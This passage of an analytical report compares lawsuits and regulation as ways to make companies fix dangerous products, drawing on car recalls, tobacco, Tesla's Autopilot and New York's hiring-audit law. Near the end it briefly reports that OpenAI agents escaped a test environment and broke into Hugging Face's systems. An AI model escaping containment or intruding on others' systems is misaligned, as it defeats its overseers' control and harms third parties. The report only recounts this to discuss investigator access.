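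These estimates look too large. In a government survey of 5,471 crashes, which Mashaw and Harfst cite, the condition of the vehicle accounted for only 2.4%, and bad maintenance explained some of those. If that is right, the estimates imply that 10% more recalls would prevent between a third and two-thirds of all crashes caused by the vehicle's condition. Taking a recalled car to the dealer might have other benefits, such as new brake pads, and a survey could miss defects that contributed to a crash without being its main cause. Still, the true effect on the number of accidents is probably smaller.

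However, counting accidents misses part of the benefit, because some defects kill people in crashes that had another cause. The Takata inflators did this, and so did the GM switch, by disabling airbags.

### Whether the threat of a lawsuit speeds up recalls

In theory, liability could hasten a recall, because a company that hides a known defect risks punitive damages. It could also delay one, because a company that announces a recall tells every injured customer whom to sue. American courts slightly reduce the incentive to delay, because they generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair as proof that the original product was defective.

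The best statistical evidence concerns lawsuits by shareholders. Several US states have made it harder for shareholders to sue managers on the company's behalf, and because they adopted these laws at different times, researchers could treat the changes as a natural experiment. *The Boeing Lesson* (Hoffmann, Cheong and colleagues, 2024) found that companies became less likely to recall products after the laws reduced the risk to their managers. This suggests that some managers recall products partly to protect themselves. It does not show that injury suits have the same effect, since the company usually pays for those, not its managers.

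A study of 584 voluntary recalls by 125 consumer-product companies between 1992 and 2016 found that managers also consider who will get the blame. Carrier Management (2022) reports that recalls were 77% more common in roughly the first three years of a chief executive's tenure. A new chief executive can blame a defect on the previous one. Ball, one of the researchers, said loose regulation by the CPSC gave companies room to time their recalls this way.

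### The retreat from standards to recalls

Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, who have studied NHTSA since the 1980s, think the United States came to rely too much on recalls. Congress created the agency in 1966 mainly to write standards that would force carmakers to develop safer technology, and recalls were almost an afterthought. By the mid-1980s, the agency had largely stopped writing major standards and was recalling millions of cars.

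Mashaw and Harfst blame the legal system more than the agency. Manufacturers could challenge a standard in court before anyone had to comply with it, and NHTSA lost six of the ten such cases between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted real-world proof that a technology was practical, which was almost impossible to supply if no manufacturer used the technology yet. But in recall cases, the same courts only required NHTSA to show that a safety-related part had failed in more than a trivial number of cars, even if no one had been hurt.

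In 1974, many new cars had a device that kept them from starting until the driver buckled up, and the public hated it. Congress banned the device, although safety advocates thought it could save 10,000 lives a year. The same law gave NHTSA stronger powers over recalls.

Mashaw and Harfst consider recalls worse for safety than standards because a recall can only restore a car to the condition its maker intended. Most crashes involve a driver's mistake or a bad road. A standard can make such a crash less likely or easier to survive, and a recall normally cannot. When NHTSA began writing standards again around 2000, it mostly required equipment that manufacturers were already installing. Mashaw and Harfst argue that thousands of people died because the rule that made airbags common came years after airbags were ready.

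The law professor Coglianese disputed this history in 2013, telling a Senate subcommittee that the empirical evidence did not support claims that rulemaking had slowed and recalls had surged. Mashaw and Harfst also concede that nobody has properly measured the benefits of recalls, so their low opinion of recalls is partly a judgment. Their central point is still persuasive, and it applies to lawsuits too, because a court in a product case usually asks whether one product was defective and seldom whether a whole industry could do better.

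### Tobacco

Smokers sued cigarette companies for four decades and won almost nothing. The states did much better when they sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. In November 1998, 46 states settled with the four largest companies for about $206bn over 25 years. The companies also agreed to stop advertising with billboards, cartoon characters and branded merchandise, and to publish millions of pages of internal documents.

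Smoking fell afterwards, mostly because of higher prices rather than the rules on conduct. To pay for the settlement, the companies almost immediately raised prices by 45 cents a pack, about a fifth of the retail price. Economists usually estimate that a 10% price increase reduces smoking by about 4%, so this one should have reduced it by about 8%. Cigarette consumption fell by about 6% in 1999, so the price increase is enough to explain the fall without the advertising limits.

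There is also direct evidence that companies worked around the limits. Charles King and Michael Siegel found in 2001 that companies spent about as much in 2000 as in 1998 advertising teenagers' preferred brands in magazines that many teenagers read. Total marketing spending more than doubled between 1998 and 2003, mainly because of discounts, which offset some of the price increase. But the settlement also paid for a youth anti-smoking campaign. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues estimated in 2005 that it explained about 22% of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002.

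The settlement therefore worked a bit like a tax and left cigarettes as deadly as before. Because the annual payments depended on sales, the states also gained a financial interest in the industry's survival. The equivalent for a chatbot company would be a settlement that raised subscription prices and restricted advertising but did not change the model.

### What the cases have in common, and how far to trust them

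Lawsuits were better at uncovering facts than at getting products changed. They exposed the GM switch and the tobacco companies' documents, but some of the people who learned about a danger this way had reasons to keep it quiet. Regulators could act for everyone, but they repeatedly failed to notice or pursue evidence they already had. Journalists had to prompt them over the Firestone tyres and the Simplicity cribs. The most complete fix was the crib standard, which changed every new crib and did not depend on owners to act.

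These cases are a poor sample because they are famous for going badly wrong. NHTSA said in 2015 that its defect investigations had led to 1,889 recalls in ten years, and few of those led to a Senate hearing. When a company quietly corrects a design because its lawyers are worried or because it has to meet a standard, there is no scandal to study. The histories therefore make both lawsuits and regulators look worse than they usually are, and they are better evidence of how each can fail than of how often each does.

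## Tesla's driver-assistance software under recalls, jury verdicts and a state licensing agency

Regulators and injured people have both pressed Tesla for years to change its driver-assistance software. Most chatbot cases are still at an early stage, so Tesla's software allows a fuller comparison of regulation and lawsuits.

### What the software does and how it can fail

Autopilot combines cruise control that matches the speed of the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane (Electrek, 2026). Full Self-Driving, which costs extra, can also follow a route, turn, change lanes and park. Despite the names, the driver must always watch the road and take over when the software makes a mistake.

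Critics mainly allege that the software makes it easy for drivers to stop paying attention. When a car steers itself correctly for hours, the driver has little to do and eventually looks at a phone. If the car then encounters something the software cannot handle, such as a fire engine parked across the lane, neither the driver nor the software brakes.

### The federal investigation and the recall

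The US road-safety agency NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after cars using Autopilot repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles, according to its *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). The agency later reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use, but set many aside because another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the data were too poor.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the remaining crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. In another 145, the car lost its grip on a slippery road. In 111, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on.

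The timing of the crashes is the strongest evidence that drivers were not paying attention. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. In 59 of them it was at least five seconds, long enough for a car at 60 miles an hour to travel about 440 feet. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked in the last second or not at all. Drivers crashed this way even though they had satisfied Tesla's attention checks.

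NHTSA also compared Autopilot with similar systems and called Tesla an outlier because it combined weak checks on driver attention with software that drivers could use in many conditions. Autosteer resisted drivers' steering adjustments and then switched off, which may have discouraged them from staying involved in the driving. Rival systems allowed the adjustments and then resumed.

NHTSA discussed its concerns with Tesla from October 2023, and on 12 December Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars. Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update with five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

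1. Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. With this setting on, overriding the steering by accident also turns off the cruise control, so the car slows down noticeably.
2. Attention checks became stricter near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways.
3. The software monitored drivers more closely just after they turned Autopilot on.
4. Drivers lost Autopilot for a week if the software had forced it off three or five times for inattention, depending on whether the car had a usable cabin camera.
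5. Warnings became larger and moved higher up the screen on two models.

Tesla delivered the update far faster than garages could have repaired the cars. Figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) imply that about 90% of the cars had the update by the end of March 2024 and 98% a year later, well above the usual completion rate for car recalls.

### Whether the update worked

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed the main investigation and opened another into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. These crashes included all three types from the original investigation.

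Those 20 crashes show that the update did not eliminate the problem, though it may have reduced it. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types in roughly the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month. Twenty in a little over four months would be a large improvement if the counts were comparable, but they probably aren't, because the later count was preliminary and reports can arrive late. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven with and without the update, which the agency would need to calculate crash rates.

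The laboratory evidence is less encouraging. NHTSA's vehicle research centre tested cars with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. This was a preliminary test of one condition, and the update may do more when the camera can see the driver's face. But it was a sensible condition to test, because a driver can cover the camera to avoid the checks.

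The single-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road. Drivers had to turn it on in a menu, and could turn it off again while driving. Tesla also changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring after Autopilot starts, and NHTSA asked why. The agency also asked whether Tesla had ever estimated how many crashes the new features would prevent. Asking this before two million cars received the update would have been more useful. The inquiry appears to still be open as of December 2026.

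### Software updates as recall remedies

Because software is easy to change, a company can also fix a safety problem without calling the fix a recall. NHTSA had already asked Tesla to explain an Autopilot safety update released this way, according to Teslarati's *NHTSA wants Tesla to explain why it improved Autopilot safety*. Tesla also left two relevant updates out of the 2023 recall, one to reduce skids on wet roads and one to reduce crashes in turn lanes. These updates may well have made the cars safer, but outside a recall, the company does not have to file quarterly reports on how many cars have the fix, and outsiders may not know there was a defect.

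Other companies' software recalls have had similar problems. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, completed an update in November 2025 to stop its cars from breaking the rules around school buses. NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later because most of the incidents had happened after the update, CBT News reports.

Full Self-Driving has gone through the early stages of the same process. It relies on cameras, so it must detect when glare, fog or dust blinds them. NHTSA began investigating this in October 2024, and in March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software gave either no warning or one only just before impact.

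Tesla started work on an update to this warning system on 28 June 2024, one day after it sent NHTSA a report on a fatal crash in November 2023. The timing suggests that the duty to report crashes may have prompted the work, although an internal review could have led to both the report and the update. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know which cars had the update.

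Another investigation concerns cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes while using Full Self-Driving. It began in October 2025 with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). After Tesla updated the software for a feature that moves parked cars by remote control, NHTSA closed its investigation of that feature without a recall. The agency knew of about 100 crashes, none of which had hurt anyone, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

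### Tesla's figures on crashes

Tesla says its software makes driving safer, and publishes figures in which its cars travel farther between crashes with Autopilot on than with it off. NHTSA found large gaps in the data behind these figures. Tesla mostly gets automatic reports only of crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and airbags go off in 18% of the crashes that police record. A car may also fail to report a crash if it has no signal or the impact breaks its antenna.

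These gaps affect crashes with and without Autopilot, so they do not necessarily make Autopilot look safer in a comparison among Teslas, but they would make Teslas look much too safe in a comparison with all crashes in police records. The mix of roads is a bigger problem, because people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose Autopilot has no effect on safety, and every car crashes once per 4 million miles on highways and once per million miles elsewhere. If highways account for 90% of the miles driven with Autopilot and 40% of the miles driven without it, cars will average about 3.1 million miles between crashes with Autopilot and 1.4 million without it, which would make Autopilot look more than twice as safe.

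NHTSA's crash review also cannot show whether Autopilot reduces crashes overall, because it did not count the crashes that Autopilot prevented. Even if Autopilot does reduce crashes, it could still have a defect that kills people, and better attention checks would make it safer.

### The lawsuits

For years Tesla did well in court. In 2023, California juries sided with the company in two Autopilot trials, one over a death. In 2024, just before trial, it reached a confidential settlement with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in a Model X.

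Tesla's main defence is that the driver is responsible, and sometimes the evidence supports this. After a Model 3 crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

The defence failed in Miami in August 2025. George McGee had been driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo in 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The jury put 33% of the blame on Tesla and ordered it to pay about $43m as its share of the compensation and $200m in punitive damages, about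 $243m in total. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60m.

Tesla argued afterwards that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla's argument has some force, since McGee chose to look away from the road. But NHTSA had concluded that this kind of misuse was foreseeable, and a company can reduce a foreseeable danger even when the driver is mostly to blame.

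Tesla has appealed, and the case still appears to be pending in December 2026. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the total to about $170m. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, objects that the verdict would create a duty to adopt features that are not industry standard. NHTSA's comparison with rival systems weakens that objection, at least for attention checks.

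The case also shows how hard victims may have to work for evidence. According to Electrek, Tesla told the plaintiffs it had no record of certain crash data, but an outside researcher retrieved the data, and the judge penalised Tesla for deliberate violations. Few families could afford that kind of investigation, and many cases are still settled privately. In September 2026, Tesla settled another suit over an Autopilot death, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

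Customers who say Tesla misled them about Full Self-Driving have an even harder task. In October 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that they could not sue as a class, because they had not proved that every member saw the same claim on Tesla's website (Law360, *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*). Few buyers will find it worthwhile to sue alone.

The Miami verdict did not clearly lead to any change in the software. The most likely example is Tesla's decision in January 2026 to stop including Autosteer in new American cars. Buyers who want automatic steering must now subscribe to Full Self-Driving for $99 a month. Fear of further verdicts may have contributed to the decision, but subscription revenue is an obvious motive, and a California ruling against the Autopilot name had come only weeks earlier. Spread over the two million recalled cars, the verdict costs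 about $120 a car, or roughly five weeks of subscription fees. A single loss of this size may not change Tesla's plans, though a series of them could.

### California's case over the names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state. In 2022 it accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Names can also affect safety, because a driver who thinks the car can drive itself has less reason to watch the road. NHTSA raised the same concern and noted that other carmakers generally use more modest words such as "assist".

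Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them, and that the case violated its right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). The company also said it had always told customers that they must supervise the software.

An administrative judge found the names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV accepted the findings but softened the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently dropped the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or have its sales licence suspended.

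Tesla complied in time and had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing by 17 February 2026, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The threat of a month without sales led Tesla to comply within 60 days, after the accusation alone had failed to do so for three years. But Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla also sued on 13 February to overturn the ruling, and that suit seems to be unresolved.

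### How the changes score

The table applies the four tests of an effective fix to the main changes.

| Change | On by default? | Works when tested? | Resists workarounds? | Lasts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pull setting | No, in cars already sold | No public result | No, drivers can turn it off | Only if drivers keep it on |
| Stricter attention checks and larger warnings | Yes | No earlier warnings with the camera covered | Doubtful | Partly, since Tesla has altered one check |
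| One-week suspension | Yes | No public result | Doubtful, since drivers who passed the old checks still crashed | Unknown |
| Update for poor visibility | Unclear which cars have it | Might have affected 3 of 9 crashes, according to Tesla | Not applicable | Unknown |
| New names | Yes | No public result | Weak, since owners already know the old names | Depends on Tesla's lawsuit |
| No Autosteer in new cars | Yes | No public result | No, buyers can subscribe to Full Self-Driving | Tesla could reverse it |

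None of the changes clearly passes all four tests, and most fail the second for lack of evidence. The stricter checks and suspensions are the most promising, because they reached nearly every car and targeted the problem NHTSA had found. Comparing crash rates before and after the update would show whether they worked, and Tesla has much of the data needed to calculate those rates.

It is clearer why Tesla made these changes than how much they improved safety. Tesla made the recall changes after NHTSA presented its findings, and dropped the name "Autopilot" in California to keep its licence. Regulators therefore prompted most of the changes in the table, including some weak ones. Lawsuits have so far cost Tesla money and exposed evidence, but nobody has publicly traced a specific safety improvement to them.

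## Field studies of compliance that changes paperwork but not conduct

NHTSA could judge Tesla's recall by counting crashes. Many legal duties are vaguer, and a company can appear to meet them by writing a policy, appointing an officer or publishing a report. Researchers have studied whether such steps change what companies do, mostly in employment and privacy law and more recently in the regulation of hiring algorithms.

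### How a policy becomes proof of compliance

The best-known account of symbolic compliance comes from Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at the University of California, Berkeley. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but was vague about what employers had to do to comply. In Edelman's account, they responded with measures that outsiders could see, such as written policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures to other employers, and within a few decades they had become standard good practice.

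Most federal judges had led organisations or represented large ones as lawyers, so they saw policies such as grievance procedures as signs of a well-run workplace. They began to treat a policy's existence as evidence that the employer had obeyed the law, even when nobody had shown that the policy worked. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) call this legal endogeneity, because the organisations a law is supposed to control help decide what it means. This can happen without anyone acting cynically, since a personnel manager may sincerely believe in a grievance procedure that employees are too frightened to use.

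Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, measured how often federal judges deferred to employers' policies in discrimination cases. They took a random sample of 1,024 trial and appeal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, and trained law students recorded how each judge treated 45 kinds of policy, office and procedure. A judge "deferred" to a policy by using it as evidence that the employer hadn't discriminated, either without examining whether it worked or despite strong evidence that it didn't.

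In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, an employee said her immediate supervisor had harassed her, but her employer's policy required her to complain to that same supervisor. The court accepted this but ruled for the employer because "any reasonable policy will do".

Judges deferred more often over time. Trial judges deferred in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35% by 1999. Appeals courts deferred in no opinions before 1980 and in almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

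Employees won at least a partial victory in 43% of the sampled opinions. Each policy a judge deferred to was associated with about two-thirds lower odds of such a victory, equivalent to a drop from a 43% chance to about 20%. A policy the judge had not examined helped the employer almost as much as one the judge had examined and found adequate.

This does not prove that deference caused employees to lose, because a judge who has already decided that a claim is weak may mention the employer's policies just to support the decision. Krieger and colleagues tested some versions of this objection and found that the association remained when they compared opinions by the same judge, so it does not simply reflect some judges being hostile to employees. It was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees more. But weak claims may also give judges less reason to examine a policy closely,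 and the study could not fully rule out this explanation.

The findings reflect badly on courts as well as on vague statutes. In the earlier example of a chatbot maker choosing between a banner and a real fix, the banner was worthwhile because judges gave the company credit for it. Krieger and colleagues provide evidence that judges do give such credit, at least in employment cases.

Judges may be less easily impressed in some chatbot cases. In the employment cases, they deferred most readily when they had to work out an employer's intent, which nobody can observe directly. A claim that a chatbot's design was defective depends more on what the chatbot did, and the family may have logs of that. But in a negligence claim, a safety policy and an advisory board could impress a judge or jury much as a grievance procedure does.

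### Compliance programmes and privacy law

Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, made a broader version of this argument in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). Many areas of American law reduce a company's liability if it has an effective internal compliance programme. Krawiec found little evidence that these programmes prevent misconduct, and argued that many are just for show and that courts cannot reliably tell them from effective ones. If so, reducing liability for companies with programmes could lead them to spend more on compliance without making anybody safer.

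In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Ari Waldman applied Edelman's theory to privacy, using interviews with people who do compliance work. He argued that companies hand their legal duties to compliance staff and outside vendors, who reduce those duties to forms, checklists and paper trails. A company can then document every decision about personal data and still collect as much as before. Interviews are good evidence of how staff understand their jobs but cannot show how much data a company would have collected without the law. The fall in tracking after the GDPR took effect suggests that privacy law can also change conduct, at least while regulators are watching.

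### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring software rather than consumer products, is probably the best-studied attempt to make companies test AI for a particular harm. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. According to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use certain automated hiring tools unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

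The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Federal officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though this is a rule of thumb and not a legal limit.

About five months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found audits from 18 and notices from 13. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, only 267 of the employers had jobs open in the city at the time. Among those, the students found 14 audits and 12 notices, or about 5% and 4%.

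The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, and the researchers then asked employers to correct any errors. The sample included many companies that recruit Cornell graduates or offer popular internships, so the percentages may not apply to all employers in the city. But an audit that a trained student cannot find in half an hour is unlikely to help an ordinary applicant.

Nobody could tell how many of the other employers had broken the law. When no audit could be found, the employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law did not cover its tool, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have posted the audit somewhere hard to find or sent its notices by email, or it might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can confirm that an employer has complied but cannot confirm that it hasn't.

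### How the wording produced this result

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, a tool substantially assists a decision if its output is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides conclusions from other factors. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different legal duties. As Consumer Reports points out, an employer could use AI to analyse a candidate's voice and body language and escape the law by giving equal weight to two other factors. Nobody outside the company would know if the hiring manager still paid most attention to the AI's score.

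*Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), which drew on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, found that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of the tools it covers until most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and from the companies that build the tools. The law puts its duties on employers, who often lease the software and cannot see how it works. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the rules largely leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

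Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose audit finds a low one can keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The drafters hoped that applicants would avoid employers with bad results, and that the loss of applicants and reputation would push employers towards fairer software. This requires that applicants can find the audit, understand it and afford to look elsewhere.

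The risk of lawsuits may also have discouraged employers from publishing their audits. An audit that shows a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue under federal law, so a lawyer might reasonably advise an employer not to publish it. Ramakrishnan has the same worry about AI companies' safety tests. A transparency rule works badly if companies can be sued over the bad results they publish but face no consequences for hiding them.

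At the maximum penalty of $1,500 a day, a violation that lasted a year would cost almost $550,000. But according to Wright and colleagues, enforcement relies on complaints, and the department has no power to investigate proactively. They knew of no complaints when they published, and applicants cannot sue under the law. An applicant rejected by a tool usually has no way to know that the employer should have published an audit.

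### What later audits found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, reports that the department checked 32 companies and identified one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible ones. The vague definition therefore cannot explain all the missing compliance, since a more careful inspection under the same law found many more possible problems.

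The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DCI sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.)

Even the employers that published audits often revealed little. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. The 2024 study found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8, but both figures can be right because each audit contains many ratios.

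Missing data made many of the ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Suppose, for example, that a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be women, which gives a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 45 of 150 women, or 30%, and the ratio falls to 0.6. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them, the ratio rises to about 1.27.

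Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if everyone with missing data belonged to one group, which is very unlikely. Under the milder assumption that these applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the share fell to 28%. The published ratios therefore do little to rule out discrimination, though these figures don't show that the tools discriminated.

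Auditors may also use invented "test data" if an employer has too few real applicants, and about 16% of the reports did. Some auditors created the scores with a random-number generator, so the scores don't measure how the tool treats real people. Other test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

Auditors may also pool data from several employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for apparently telling auditors to combine data from different jobs and employers. Suppose two employers use the same tool with different settings, and each gets 100 applications from men and 100 from women. The tool selects 50 men and 30 women for one employer, and 30 men and 50 women for the other. At each employer, the selection rate for the less-selected sex is 0.6 times the rate for the other sex. In the pooled data, the tool has selected 80 of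 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the ratio is 1 and no disparity appears.

Despite these problems, some employers and vendors described their audits as proof that a tool was free of bias. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that said tools had passed various standards, including in audits that lacked data on the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which it failed a tool. Employers may have withheld failed audits, but either way readers see only the passing ones.

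The law created a market for auditors and gave the public some information it would not otherwise have. Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination, because there is no reliable count of the tools in use or record of how they treated applicants before it.

### When compliance becomes real

A policy that begins as a gesture can still become effective. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's book on civil rights, raises the question of when symbolic measures might be effective. Employment research partly answers it. Krieger and colleagues describe a study by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, which found that diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little to help women and minorities become managers. Measures with concrete goals did help when somebody held the employer to them, as in agreements where federal contractors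 accepted targets and timetables for hiring or promotion.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised the Environmental Protection Agency to find and report their own violations. Sites were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of compliance.

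One explanation for why inspection helped and explicit threats did not is that a company under threat promises whatever will end the threat, while regular inspection gives it a continuing reason to follow through. A chatbot maker that announces a safety programme during a lawsuit may be in the same position as the threatened sites. But the sites chose whether to make the promise, so those that promised without being threatened may have been more committed from the start.

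*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on fairness, safety, privacy and related problems in AI companies. Regulation seems to influence what these people pay attention to. Staff ranked privacy first in all four surveys that compared concerns, which fits the strength of privacy law. European staff often said they had learned about these issues through EU rules, while staff in the United States and Britain more often mentioned company policy and public debate.

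Studies before 2023 often found that developers tested for bias only after a public incident or because one employee cared. Later studies found more companies with regular procedures and specialist staff. But in finance, healthcare and human resources, where discrimination and privacy laws already applied, companies often formally required fairness testing without providing systematic support or people who knew how to do it. Some staff also worried that documentation would become something done only to show compliance.

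Deng and colleagues think that expected regulation can prompt companies to build up their safety work before it takes effect. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Most of the studies relied on interviews with staff, only two were controlled experiments, and none of these methods measures whether a product harmed fewer people. Five of the nine researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI products.

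### What separates real compliance from symbolic compliance

These studies and the earlier evidence on inspections suggest five conditions that make compliance harder to fake. The table compares Local Law 144 with a hypothetical standard for how a chatbot responds to suicidal users.

| Condition | Local Law 144 | Possible chatbot standard |
|---|---|---|
| A measure of outcomes | Impact ratios, but no pass mark | A maximum rate of dangerous replies in test conversations |
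| Outside testing | By an auditor the employer hires | By testers whom a regulator or court appoints |
| Access to data | Left largely to auditors to obtain | Test accounts, plus records showing that testers used the public version |
| A clear breach | Difficult to establish, since employers judge whether the law covers them | Any result above the maximum |
| Repeated inspection | A yearly audit, but enforcement that relies on complaints | New tests after each major update |

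How much access testers need depends on what they are looking for. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied what the networks could see. For measuring a gap between two groups, more test questions and computing power helped more than access to the model's internal workings. Access mattered most for catching a developer that had swapped in the model's response to a different question. These two experiments used small models built for the purpose, so the results may not hold for a large chatbot. Still, the results suggest that outsiders could measure dangerous replies with ordinary accounts but might need deeper access to detect cheating.

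Companies do not readily give that access. Goyal and colleagues describe an investigation at OpenAI after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Such an investigation can still find useful facts, but the company has a lot of control over which ones.

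### Whether settlements or statutes are more likely to meet the conditions

A private settlement seems the least likely to secure lasting checks on a company's conduct. A family that settles has no means to keep inspecting a chatbot for years, and the terms are often secret. Once the case ends, nobody may have both the right and the resources to check what the company does.

A public settlement with a state can be much stronger. Officials may negotiate it after seeing internal documents, so they can write terms for a particular product and define a breach precisely. They can also ask for an outside monitor and return to the judge if the company breaks its promises. But the company helps write the terms, and it has good reason to offer training, policies and a new committee instead of a test it might fail. Krieger and colleagues warn that formal policies adopted under settlements and court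 decrees may prevent less discrimination than people think.

A statute can cover every company and fund repeated inspections, which few settlements can do, but it can also be as weak as Local Law 144. Legislators often write statutes before they know how the product fails, and the companies covered can lobby to narrow the definitions. A statute that includes a test and funds an inspector is therefore the most likely to meet all five conditions, though a detailed public settlement may well be better than a vague statute. This conclusion is a judgment about incentives. Counting the terms in actual settlements and statutes would provide better evidence.

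The agreements with federal contractors suggest that lawsuits and regulation can be combined. Each agreement set targets for a particular employer, as a settlement can, but a government agency negotiated it and could hold the employer to the results.

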